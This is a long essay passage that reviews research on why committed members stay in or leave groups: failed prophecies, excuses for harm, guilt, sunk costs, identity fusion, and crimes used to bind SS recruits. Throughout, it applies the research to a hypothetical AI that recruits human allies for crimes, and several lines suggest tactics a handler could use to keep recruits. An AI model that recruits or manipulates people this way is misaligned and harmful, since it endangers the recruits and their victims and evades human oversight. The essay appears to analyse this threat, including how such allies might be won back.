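The most famous evidence about committed believers comes from a small group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, told her followers that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them beforehand. Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no saucers came, the most committed members believed more firmly than before and began seeking converts, although they had previously avoided publicity.

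*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares *When Prophecy Fails* with the researchers' own notes, recently unsealed by an archive. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's chief supporter, had written to editors about the flood, and members had tried hard to persuade teenagers who came to the house. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to arrive. Martin's followers compiled 24 volumes of her later teachings, in which Kelly found no defence of the prophecy.

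The researchers had also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that they and their paid observers made up a third of the membership. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, Riecken walked out and Laughead followed him. When Riecken said he was losing faith and asked for help, Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Only then did Martin write the message saying that the group's goodness had saved the world.

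Laughead had lost his job over the prophecy, and his speech is what Festinger's theory would predict of such a man. But he gave it because a supposed fellow believer had begged him for comfort. Kelly also lists later studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies weakened conviction or recruiting.

Kelly's case also has a weakness, because Martin recanted by telling a magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to collect anyone physically, which itself explains the failure away. She and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space, and the historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had deepened. The Harmon-Joneses reply that Festinger never said such a surge of belief would always happen or last. That is fair, but a surge of a few days would not hold an ally for long. Martin's followers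 gave up the prediction and the group, but some kept the wider outlook that had drawn them in. Someone might likewise stop working for an AI and still think that machines ought to rule.

### Excuses for harm

Nobody in Martin's house had hurt anyone. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura described in more detail than Festinger how people who have hurt others excuse it. He called these excuses forms of moral disengagement, which Welsh and colleagues blamed for cheating that grows step by step.

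| Form of moral disengagement | What the man who burned the van might think |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | The fire will help to end the war. |
| Euphemistic language | It was only a job. |
| Flattering comparison | The other side burns people's homes. |
| Displaced responsibility | The handler chose the van and I followed instructions. |
| Shared responsibility | Someone else bought the petrol and someone else drove. |
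| Playing down the harm | The insurance will pay. |
| Dehumanisation | People like that are vermin. |
| Blaming the victim | He should not have worked for them. |

These excuses probably differ in how well they would hold an ally. A man who believes that the fire helped to end a war has a motive to keep believing in the cause, because if he loses faith in it he loses his excuse too. A man who thinks that the insurance will pay can leave and go on thinking so. Someone who blames everything on the handler can also keep his excuse after leaving, and may even find it easy to give evidence against the handler. On this reasoning, self-justification should keep people from defecting mainly when they have justified their crimes by the cause itself.

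Some excuses make it easier to harm people if they are available before the act. Bandura and two colleagues (1975) had students give what they thought were electric shocks to people in another room. Students who overheard an assistant describe those people as animals gave stronger shocks than students who overheard no such description. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) studied staff at American prisons that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams used more of these excuses than guards who took no part, while staff who comforted the condemned and the families used few. The work may have taught the executioners to think this way, but officers who already thought this way may also have been more willing to do it.

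The insect-killing experiments avoid that problem because participants were assigned the heavier practice round at random. *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), the first report on these experiments by Martens and colleagues, also reports that the heavier round led to more killing among people who saw some similarity between themselves and insects, who presumably had more to feel bad about. After that round, those who went on to kill more ended up in a better mood. Both findings fit the idea that people kill again partly to convince themselves that the first killing was all right.

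If people do further harm to justify harm they have already done, a recruited ally may want to do more of it even when nobody is pressing him. The evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion, since it comes from students who were asked to kill insects, and rating one's similarity to an insect is an odd measure. The experimenter also approved of the killing, whereas the police and neighbours of a recruited arsonist would not approve of his fires.

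### Guilt

Discomfort over a crime can lead people to make amends instead of excuses. Carlsmith and Alan Gross (1969) had some participants give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and others merely sound a buzzer. Afterwards, someone asked them to make telephone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees. Those who thought they had given shocks agreed far more often, apparently because they wanted to make up for what they had done, even through an unrelated good deed. Jonathan Freedman, of the foot-in-the-door experiments, and two colleagues (1967) also found that guilty people were more willing to help, but less so if helping meant meeting the person they had wronged.

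An ally who feels guilty may therefore be open to an approach from the authorities, particularly one that offers him something useful to do and does not start with his victims. But a handler can also use guilt. Someone who wants to make amends is easier to persuade in general, and the handler can present the next task as the one that will make the earlier ones worthwhile.

It also seems to matter whether people condemn the act or themselves. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014) studied 476 inmates of an American jail and followed their records after release. Inmates prone to guilt, who regretted particular things they had done, were less likely to reoffend in the first year. Those prone to shame, who felt that they were bad people, tended to blame others, which was linked to more reoffending, but shame without this blame was linked to less. Telling an ally that he is a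 monster could therefore push him towards the last line of Bandura's list, though the study measured reoffending, not whether people leave a cause.

Guilt has driven some people out, and a few of them into strong defection. Sean O'Callaghan took part in two killings for the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, as a teenager in 1974. By his own account, he began to turn against it when a senior comrade, hearing that a bomb had killed a policewoman, said he hoped she had been pregnant. O'Callaghan left and moved to England. In 1979 he rejoined the IRA to inform on it to the Irish police, and in 1988 he walked into an English police station and confessed to both killings. Republicans disputed much of his story, and an informer has good reason to claim remorse as his motive. But the confession is harder to explain without remorse, because he was free when he made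 it and it sent him to prison for eight years.

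## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

An ally can stop believing in a cause and still feel that leaving would waste what he has given it, whether that is his savings, ten years of his life or a friend who died. Someone who justifies his crimes comes to think better of the cause, but sunk costs can hold an ally whose opinion of it has not improved. Similarly, people who keep putting money into a failing business rarely come to like it more. They continue so that the money they have already spent won't be wasted.

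### Why past spending should not count

Economists advise comparing each option's future costs and benefits and ignoring what has already been spent. Suppose a man has put $30,000 into a workshop meant to earn money for the cause. It needs another $10,000 and would then have a one-in-five chance of earning $40,000. The new $10,000 would bring back $8,000 on average, so he should close the workshop despite the $30,000 already spent.

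He may pay anyway, because he sees closing as a certain loss of $30,000 and paying as a chance to get even. That chance appeals to him because, according to the prospect theory that psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. If, for illustration, the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in thousands of dollars, closing causes 5.5 units of pain for certain. Paying causes 6.3 units four times in five and none otherwise, an average of 5.1, so he pays. A newcomer who had spent nothing would refuse the same offer, because for him the likely loss of $10,000 outweighs the slim chance of ending up $30,000 ahead.

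Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, adopted this account and added a motive, the wish not to seem wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aeroplane

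Arkes and Blumer also ran a field study at Ohio University's theatre. The seller randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a $15 season ticket either the full price, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The result is weaker than its fame suggests, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the early difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

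Their other well-known evidence comes from a questionnaire. Students imagined running a company that had completed 90 per cent of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining money to finish. Only 10 of 60 other students said they would spend $1 million to build such a plane from scratch.

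These two offers differ in more than the sunk cost. The first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the second would get a $1 million plane. To address this, Arkes and Blumer asked a third group about a new plane costing the full $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But they never offered anyone a $10 million plane for $1 million with nothing already spent, which would have isolated the sunk cost. Some of the 41 may simply have thought that finishing was a bargain.

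Studies with real stakes have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for a better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket, and the general tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of the effect. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, Ned Augenblick studied auctions in which every bid costs a non-refundable fee. He traces the auctioneers' high profits partly to bidders who become less willing to quit as their fees mount. But players in a computer treasure hunt mostly ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. In another experiment, the same people honoured sunk costs in imaginary scenarios and did the reverse in real choices.

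Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 results and found clear evidence of the sunk-cost effect. They looked only at money, whereas an ally may have given mostly time and effort. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated earlier experiments that had suggested time matters less. In one scenario, time already spent swayed people about as much as money did. Bogdanov (2026) found a similar effect for mental effort. When the next step was demanding, people were more likely to continue if they had already worked hard.

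### Responsibility for the first failure

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, 240 business students played the finance chief of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for development, while others learned that another executive had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had picked a division that went on to do badly gave it about $13 million on average. When the chosen division did well, or another executive had chosen it, students gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

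Staw argued that the students gave more to prove that their first decision had been right. If so, an ally who chose his own crime would be harder to win back than one who carried out someone else's plan. But when Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to a larger sample, they did not reproduce his finding (Economics and Business Review, 2021). Their 365 participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. However, they left out a step in which Staw's students had to justify their choice in writing, which may have affected the result.

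Other tests have given Staw more support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Responsibility probably matters in some circumstances, but nobody can yet reliably say which.

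### What makes people persist or stop

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that people persist more after spending more money or time. However, projects that have used up more of their budget are usually also nearer completion. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) varied the two separately, people were more willing to continue a project that was nearly finished, but the amount already spent made no difference. This suggests that closeness to completion causes more of the persistence than past spending does, although it is partly a good reason to continue, since less remains to pay. A handler could exploit it by telling a recruit before every job that the cause is one job away from victory.

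There is less evidence that fear of looking foolish is a separate cause of escalation, though people have reason to fear it. In four experiments and a replication by Umphres (2020), 2,754 American adults rated people who persisted after an investment as warmer, more competent and more confident than people who gave up. Yet decision makers in related experiments escalated as often in private as in public. They may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they applied them even without an audience. If so, an ally who works for an AI in secret could still feel ashamed to give up.

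Training in economics does not seem to reduce the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had paid for two ski trips but could take only one. About a third chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, whether or not they had studied economics. Roth and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from such training across studies, but they found that older adults were less susceptible than younger ones. Teenagers may therefore be more susceptible than older recruits.

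Simonson and Staw (1992) reported that people escalated less when they expected others to judge how they had reached a decision. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, which failed. In three experiments reported by Doerflinger (2017), two of them based on poker, participants who had decided in advance to stop and think at a critical point were less likely to stick to a failing course. A recruit would have to make such a plan before he was deeply involved, and his handler would be unlikely to suggest it.

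### When staying is reasonable

Someone who stays after heavy losses may still be following the economists' rule. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that past investment often carries information about the future. A person who knows a document is in one of ten boxes and has searched nine without finding it should open the tenth, because the search has shown him where the document is. Baliga and Ely (2011) propose in *Mnemonomics* that people who have forgotten why they began something treat the size of their investment as a clue that they once had good reasons. This makes sense if the reasons were sound, but it would mislead a recruit whose handler deceived him at the start.

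McAfee and colleagues also give reputation as a reason to honour past investment. Someone known for finishing what he starts finds partners more easily, so quitting even a hopeless project can make partners harder to find later. Spent money and time also limit what a person can do next. A man of fifty who has given a movement thirty years cannot train for a different career as easily as he could at twenty, so staying may now be the better of two poor options.

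Skills and friendships can tie a person to a group in the same way. Suppose a forger earns $3,000 a month making papers for an underground network and could earn $1,500 in a print shop. The years he spent learning to forge are a sunk cost, but the $1,500 difference is not, because he would lose it every month after leaving. Telling him to disregard the years he has spent would not persuade him to leave. Somebody would have to offer him better work, and perhaps new friends, since those he has may stop speaking to him.

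### Costly entry

If investment keeps people in, a group might gain by demanding sacrifices from its members. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, offers an explanation for such demands that doesn't assume anyone is making a mistake. Religious groups depend on members to join enthusiastically in activities such as singing together and caring for the sick, and they suffer when people enjoy the benefits but contribute little. Odd clothing, food rules and bans on outside pleasures drive such people away, because membership is no longer worth the trouble to them. The rules also make life outside the group less attractive or less available to those who remain. A man whose clothing puts off potential friends elsewhere will spend more of his time with the group, where he is welcome.

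Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) tested a related idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, counting rules such as celibacy, surrender of possessions and limits on contact with outsiders. The 30 religious communes tended to last longer if they had more of these demanding rules, but the 53 secular ones did not. Communes that survived may have had more time to add rules, so the religious pattern does not prove that the rules helped. The secular result is harder to reconcile with the idea that sacrifice by itself binds people, since members of secular communes had made sacrifices too. Sosis and Bressler suggested that demanding rules work better when members regard them as sacred and beyond argument.

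The evidence from communes does not show how much of the effect came from putting off half-hearted applicants and how much from binding those who joined. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) separated the two in Zambia by selling a water purifier door to door. They offered it to households at randomly chosen prices, then gave those who agreed to buy a surprise discount of random size. Households that had agreed to a higher price were more likely to use the purifier, but the price they actually paid made no difference. The higher price affected use by selecting people who wanted the purifier, rather than by making buyers want it more.

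Like the Zambian study, the Ohio theatre study separated the effect of paying more from the keenness of people willing to pay more, since everyone had asked for a ticket before hearing about a discount. It found that paying more had an effect for a while. Both studies involved small sums, so a ruinous entry price might bind people more strongly. Still, the Zambian result suggests that when a group with harsh entry requirements, such as committing a crime, has loyal members, this may be mainly because only people already inclined to be loyal were willing to join.

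### From money to crimes

*Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence that the sunk cost effect extends to wrongdoing. Participants were more willing to continue an immoral and futile act in an imagined scenario when they had already invested in it, and found such an act more acceptable after investment. The paper suggests a real example in the American government's harsh interrogation programme, which cost over $300 million and continued for years after early reports that it was not working. However, the programme's defenders disputed those reports, and officials had legal and political reasons not to admit failure. The experiments are better evidence, although their participants had not actually hurt anyone.

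A crime also differs from a bad investment because the prison sentence an offender may face lies in the future, so taking it into account is not a mistake. But he cannot undo the harm he did or become the person he was before it. He may feel that only victory would make the harm and the change in himself worthwhile, as some Americans argued during the Vietnam War that stopping short of victory would waste the lives already lost. That feeling should be strongest in a believer whose cause might still win. A courier who burned a van for $500 should feel it less, because he has already received what he did it for.

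Even for the believer, the comparison with money fails in one respect. The man with the workshop might get his $30,000 back, but a second killing cannot undo the first and adds to what the killer must later answer for. Sunk costs also matter most when someone must decide whether to contribute more. An ally who has finished his work does not face that decision. He can stop helping by doing nothing, and his past contributions do little to explain whether he will go to the police.

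## Identity fusion with a group, a leader or a cause

Some members of a group never weigh what they have given it, because they hardly think of leaving. Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group, person or cause, in which harm to it feels like harm to oneself. In *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, the 2024 revision of the theory, Swann, Klein and Gómez write that asking why a strongly fused person defends the group is like asking why anyone protects an arm or a leg. An ally who felt this way about a cause might stay even if he were convinced that he had wasted ten years on it.

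### Circles and statements

William Swann and Ángel Gómez began working on identity fusion in 2005, after the September 11 attacks and the Madrid train bombings. Their first measure was a row of pictures, each with a small circle for the person and a large one for the group. The circles overlap more from one picture to the next, until the small one lies entirely inside the large one. Researchers usually counted only people who chose that last picture as fused. In a later version, people drag the small circle across a screen, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Another measure is a verbal scale of seven statements, including "I am one with my country", "I make my country strong" and "I am strong because of my country".

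According to the classic theory of ordinary group identification, when people think of themselves as members of a group, they think less about their individual traits and see other members as interchangeable. Fused people keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals and act on it for the group, so anything that stirs them up personally should make them do more for the group. In one test, high school students sprinted, rode exercise bikes or played dodgeball. The exercise made strongly fused students more inclined to help the group, for example by giving money to a member in need.

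Fusion and identification also seem to differ in how people take defeat. After the 2008 elections in the United States and Spain, voters who were fused with their party took both its victories and its defeats personally, while those who only identified with it enjoyed the victories but distanced themselves from the defeats. A fused ally might therefore stay with a losing cause after one who only identifies with it has drifted away.

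It is still unclear whether fusion is distinct from strong identification. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. On average, fusion had a correlation of .50 with support for extreme acts on the group's behalf, compared with .37 for identification. The gap appeared in published studies but not in unpublished ones, although it held up among studies that measured both fusion and identification in the same people. One widely used identification scale, which includes the statement "When someone criticises [group], it feels like a personal insult", predicted extreme views about as well as the verbal fusion scale. That statement sounds a lot like fusion, so the identification scale may be measuring fusion, or fusion may just be identification in stronger words. The distinction matters for defection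 because fusion is supposed to persist through changes in situation that would shift identification.

### Suffering together and being alike

Researchers have concentrated on two routes to fusion. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse emphasises intense shared suffering, such as combat or a painful ritual. In his account, participants later reflect on the ordeal and it becomes part of who they are. They also know that the others remember it. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* supports the role of reflection, but at least one other study does not.

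People can also become fused with a group because they believe its members share some essence, whether genes or deeply held values. Identical twins are more fused with each other than fraternal twins are, and more willing to make sacrifices for each other. In China, India, Spain and the United States, researchers reminded people of either the genes or the core values they shared with their compatriots. Both reminders made strongly fused people more willing to endorse extreme sacrifices for their country. This suggests that a large group of strangers can come to feel like family, though the reminders worked on people who were already fused.

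Swann and colleagues think Whitehouse gives suffering too much weight. Combat can also leave people isolated and traumatised, and many close friends have never been through an ordeal together. The researchers add another cause of fusion, the feeling that others see you as you see yourself. In two experiments, making people feel that their group knew them in this way increased their fusion with it. Imprisoned gang members who felt that other members understood them were more fused with the gang. Being understood seems to bind people even when they think poorly of themselves, so flattery may not be necessary.

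### Fighters and prisoners

The best-known evidence from a war comes from Libya, where Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 revolutionaries, some of them front-line fighters and others in support roles, during the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. Nearly all of them were fused with their battalion. The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity* reports that 96 per cent were also fused with fighters in other battalions, but only 1 per cent with Libyans who supported the revolution without joining a battalion, so sharing a cause was evidently not enough to produce fusion. Asked which group they felt most connected with, 45 per cent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 per cent of those who did not fight.

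Coming under fire together may have created these bonds, or the men who bonded most readily may have ended up at the front. The survey cannot separate the two, because people answered it after taking up their roles. Records of American soldiers from the Second World War suggest both may happen. Soldiers who had bonded through combat were more fused with their company and felt more positive about fighting again.

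Gómez and colleagues have studied people more committed to an idea than to their comrades. In northern Iraq, they interviewed captured members of Islamic State and several of the forces fighting it. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* summarises their finding that the fighters who expressed the greatest willingness to sacrifice themselves had suffered the most casualties, and would give up more for their most cherished values than for their main group or their families. Jihadists in Spanish prisons were more fused with Islam than with Muslims, and said they would sacrifice more for the religion than for its followers.

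Ties to comrades and to an idea may also combine to make people more willing to sacrifice. Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014) describe a survey in a Moroccan community with links to militant jihad. Only respondents who were fused with a close, family-like group and also regarded Islamic law as sacred had an average score above the midpoint of a seven-point scale of willingness to make costly sacrifices.

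### Saying and doing

Nearly all of this evidence depends on what people say they would do. In the studies pooled by Varmann and colleagues, researchers typically asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Hurting other people is acceptable if it means protecting my group". Agreeing requires no sacrifice, and people who have just said that they make their group strong may want to sound consistent. Most of the studies also measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so it is unclear which came first. Varmann and colleagues, who include some of the theory's founders, conclude that the average correlation is probably inflated. The correlation also varied widely between studies, and 64 of the 106 results came from Spain.

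A few studies have recorded what people did later. *Identity Fusion, Extreme Pro-Group Behavior, and the Path to Defusion* (Fredman, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of transgender patients at a Barcelona hospital. Those fused with the gender group they wished to join were more than twice as likely to have had irreversible surgery two years later. The study measured fusion first and took the outcome from medical records, which is much better evidence than a questionnaire. But the patients had surgery for themselves, so the result is weak evidence about sacrifice for a group. In another study, people who felt strongly fused with Cecil, a lion killed by an American trophy hunter, were more likely to have donated to a conservation organisation nine months later.

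Two other findings bear more directly on whether fused people leave. Students who were fused with their university were more likely to still be there up to a year later. In an online political group, a measure of fusion based on members' choice of words predicted how long they remained active. Both studies measured actual behaviour, but leaving a university or an internet forum is much easier than leaving an armed group. The most fused students may also have been doing well at university, which could explain why they stayed.

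### Leaders, values and AI systems

Swann and colleagues extend the original theory, which was mainly about groups, to individuals, values, ideologies, brands and animals. They say people fuse more readily with something that is clearly defined, keeps providing whatever first attracted them, and fits the rest of who they are. Fusion with a leader can be separate from fusion with the leader's party. Most of Donald Trump's supporters were more loyal to him than to the Republican Party, while Hillary Clinton's reported more fusion with the Democratic Party than with her.

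People can fuse with a group they do not belong to. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* surveyed people who hoped to go abroad to fight alongside the Kurds, and found they were more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups. Those on the left were more fused with the Kurds when they felt their politics morally obliged them to support the Kurdish struggle. So someone could in principle fuse with AI systems as a group he regards as oppressed, with a single AI, or with the idea that machines should govern.

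An AI shares no genes with its user and has never fought beside him, but it could make him feel understood. It can remember what he has told it and treat him as the person he believes he is whenever they talk. The revised theory implies that this should encourage fusion, but also that the bond would weaken if the AI stopped providing what had attracted him. For example, a man who admired its honesty might turn against it if he caught it lying.

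The closest research on AI concerns feelings related to fusion. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) compares heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion chatbot, and describes how use of either can shift between assistant and companion. *Beyond the Prompt*, by Oliveira and Neves, studies ChatGPT through "IT identity", roughly the extent to which someone regards using a technology as part of who they are. Someone could treat a chatbot as a companion, or regard using it as part of who they are, without being willing to go to prison for it. The claim that people might fuse with an AI strongly enough to stay loyal through danger is therefore inferred from studies of leaders, causes and a lion rather than tested directly.

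### How long fusion lasts

Swann and Gómez at first called fusion irrevocable. Fredman and colleagues already thought this overstated, but reported that strongly fused people stayed remarkably steady. Researchers had followed four samples, totaling more than a thousand people, for up to 18 months, and the most fused third kept their positions relative to one another better than the rest did. Among the strongly fused, earlier and later scores correlated at .54 to .62. Their positions still shifted a lot, since the earlier scores account for only about a third of the variation in the later ones.

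How a member's fusion with the group ranks against other members' is also a poor guide to whether he will leave, because defection should depend on how strongly he feels. The average strength of fusion clearly changes, and if every member of a militia came to feel half as attached to it, many of them might go home even though their ranking stayed the same.

Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed 22,826 people in Spain over six years. Average fusion with the country, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 2.31 in 2019, 2.72 in 2020 during the pandemic, and 2.21 in 2022. In Ukraine, where they used the sliding circles, average fusion with the country rose from 0.71 shortly before the Russian invasion to 0.89 just after it began. Eight months later it was back to 0.72, although the war had not ended. Fusion with democracy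 also rose and then fell.

Each survey sampled different people, so the results cannot show that any individual's fusion rose and fell. The Spanish averages were also below the middle of the scale, so most respondents were probably never strongly fused. Still, the Ukrainian result counts somewhat against the idea that shared suffering binds people permanently. If a handler relied on one dramatic crisis to secure his recruits' loyalty, that loyalty might begin to fade within a few months.

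### When the group turns on its members

Mistreatment by the group does not reliably break fusion. In experiments on ostracism, strongly fused people became more willing to say they would fight and die for their group after it excluded them. Average fusion with Spain fell after a corruption scandal in the royal family and two attempts at secession by a prosperous region, but people felt no less close to their fellow Spaniards and were just as willing to fight for the country. An ally recruited alone by an AI would have no comrades to keep him attached in this way if he lost faith in the AI.

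Other people have left after a betrayal. Fredman and colleagues describe Mosab Hassan Yousef, the son of a founder of the Palestinian group Hamas. In an Israeli prison, he saw Hamas leaders torture and kill fellow members they accused of collaborating with Israel. He suspected that the leaders were serving their own interests, and decided he wanted no part of such a family. Yousef became an informer for Israel's security service, so he defected in the strong sense. This is one man's account of his own motives, but former jihadists have also described leaving after they found that their comrades did not live by the values that had attracted them.

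Gómez and colleagues tested something similar by asking people to recall an experience that had made them question their relationship with their group. This lowered how fused they felt at that moment, but not how fused they said they were in general. Who raises the doubt may also matter. When researchers presented people with arguments against an extremist group from sources such as an imam or a former Islamic State member, support for the group rose among those most at risk of radicalisation. An official who wants an ally to defect might therefore do better to ask him when the handler last let him down than to list the handler's crimes.

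Fused people are more willing than others to tamper with evidence to hide something damaging about their group. Fredman and colleagues point out that devotion could also lead someone to report wrongdoing, if he thinks exposing it is best for the group. An ally fused with a cause might therefore testify against a handler who had corrupted it, but he would be unlikely to testify in order to destroy the cause.

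### Separation and replacement

Studies of people separated from their group give mixed results. Women imprisoned for jihadism reported less fusion with Muslims and Islam after time in prison, but a study of men found no such change, and both samples were very small. After the defeat of the Tamil Tigers in 2009, Sri Lanka sent some former fighters through rehabilitation centres. Those who completed the programme held less extreme views than those who did not, and those who stayed in touch with former comrades held more extreme ones. Contact may sustain extreme views, or people who still hold those views may seek out their former comrades.

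Separating someone from an idea is harder than separating them from a group or a leader. Prison can keep a man away from his comrades, but he keeps his religion and has more time to think about it. If a person were fused with a particular AI, cutting off access to it might weaken the bond. It would do little to weaken someone's belief in rule by machines, since he could attach the same belief to another system.

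Swann and colleagues think the most promising approach is to give people something else to fuse with. Yousef started attending a Bible group while he was losing faith in Hamas, and many former terrorists say they cut their ties when they started a family. A new attachment can support someone who would otherwise lose a large part of himself by leaving. But it is hard to get him to want one, especially if he has committed crimes that make him unwelcome in the places he might go.

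A fused person may not need to lose his fusion to stop fighting. The loyalist politician in *Staying Engaged in Terrorism* kept his cause and pursued it through politics. Fused people favour violence mainly when they think the group is under threat. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* argues that fusion can also make people more trusting towards outsiders. In the Bangsamoro region of the Philippines, fusion was associated with trust towards another group when people thought well of that group. Reassuring allies that nobody means to harm what they love might therefore stop some of them from fighting for it. But such reassurance would be hard to offer people fused with an AI that the authorities intended to shut down.

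### Giving up crime

*Fusing concept to theory* (Newson, Cunliffe and Whitehouse, 2025) applies these ideas to ordinary offenders. Earlier research found that people often gave up crime after a turning point such as a good marriage, a steady job, military service or a move to a new neighbourhood. Newson and colleagues suggest that such changes work best when the person fuses with the new role, so that being a husband or a soldier becomes part of who he is. This is a hypothesis, and they say research has yet to show how to undo fusion effectively. A man who finds steady work may also give up crime because he has more money and less free time.

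They place some hope in the Twinning Project, which pairs British football clubs with prisons. Prisoners train as coaches, referees or stewards and earn qualifications, and the aim is for some to come to feel part of the club. The programme is associated with better behaviour, but the training and attention could help even if no prisoner fuses with the club.

Newson and colleagues also argue that condemnation can push offenders closer together, because being shunned is a painful experience they share. Among former prisoners in Britain and the United States, fusion with harmful groups was linked to reoffending. In an Australian study, former prisoners were much less fused with their families than people usually are, so many may have had no other close group to return to. The people receiving them may also matter, and there is some evidence that employers who reflect on what former prisoners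 have suffered become more willing to hire them.

This work is almost entirely about violence. Newson and colleagues know of no research on fusion and crimes such as fraud or computer misuse. An AI might use allies for these crimes more often than for violence.

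## Armed groups that make recruits take part in crimes

Recruits take time to become devoted to a group, and some may never do so. Some organisations have tried to bind doubtful members faster by making them commit a crime that would leave them with nowhere else to go.

### Blood cement in the SS

The best-known account of this practice comes from Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who investigated Nazi medical crimes in 1945 and later advised the prosecutors at Nuremberg. In *Medical Science Under Dictatorship*, Alexander (1949) wrote that the SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps, made members it suspected of disloyalty clear themselves by taking part in a crime, which tied them to the organisation for good. The SS called this Blutkitt, or blood cement. Alexander also reported, as hearsay, that Hitler took the word from a book about Genghis Khan.

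Alexander illustrated the practice with two doctors. Karl Gebhardt had treated the SS general Reinhard Heydrich, who died of an infected wound. Gebhardt came under suspicion because he had not given Heydrich sulfonamides, an early type of antibacterial drug. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told him that he could clear his name only by running a large experiment on prisoners to test whether the drugs would have helped. Gebhardt and his colleagues then infected the legs of young women captured from the Polish resistance. The other doctor, Sigmund Rascher, had lost access to a Munich institute because he was suspected of Communist sympathies. Alexander thought Rascher carried out his lethal experiments at Dachau to win back the party's acceptance.

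Neither case is good evidence that a crime secures loyalty. Gebhardt was a defendant at Nuremberg, where it would have suited him to say that Himmler had pushed him into the experiments. Rascher needed little pushing, since according to Distillations' *Leo Alexander's Unflinching Pursuit* (2020), he had long wanted to experiment on people and turned to the SS when the air force refused to let him. His crimes did not make him loyal either. He rigged the trial of a drug he had invented, and his wife took a prisoner's baby and presented it to Himmler as her own. Himmler also feared that Rascher would boast about the experiments if Germany lost the war, and he had the couple shot in April 1945. A shared crime can therefore give a leader a reason to get rid of an accomplice, which gives the accomplice a reason to run if he sees it coming.

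Alexander learned a great deal about what the doctors had done during six weeks in 1945, when he interviewed scientists and former prisoners and read Himmler's private files. He had much less evidence about why they did it, and some of his psychology was guesswork. In *Destructive and Self-Destructive Trends in Criminalized Society* (1949), he suggested that the SS committed some murders "possibly" to harden its men and tie them to the organization. He also proposed there that Himmler kept transferring SS divisions so that they would leave their dead on every battlefield.

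Researchers who looked for SS men punished for refusing to kill have found none. JTA's *Nazi Commanders Could Have Avoided Executions of Jews German Testifies* reports that Guenther Seraphim, the director of a historical institute in Göttingen, told a court that Hitler and Himmler had ordered the transfer of men who were too "soft" for executions. JTA's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS* says that the captured records of SS and police courts contain no case of anyone being sent to a concentration camp for refusing to kill Jews. An organisation that relied on blood cement would hardly have let its doubtful members avoid the killing so easily. The SS may still have used the method on particular men it distrusted, as in Alexander's examples, but there is little sign of a general policy. If men could ask for a transfer, those who stayed and killed were partly a self-selected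 group.

### The Lord's Resistance Army

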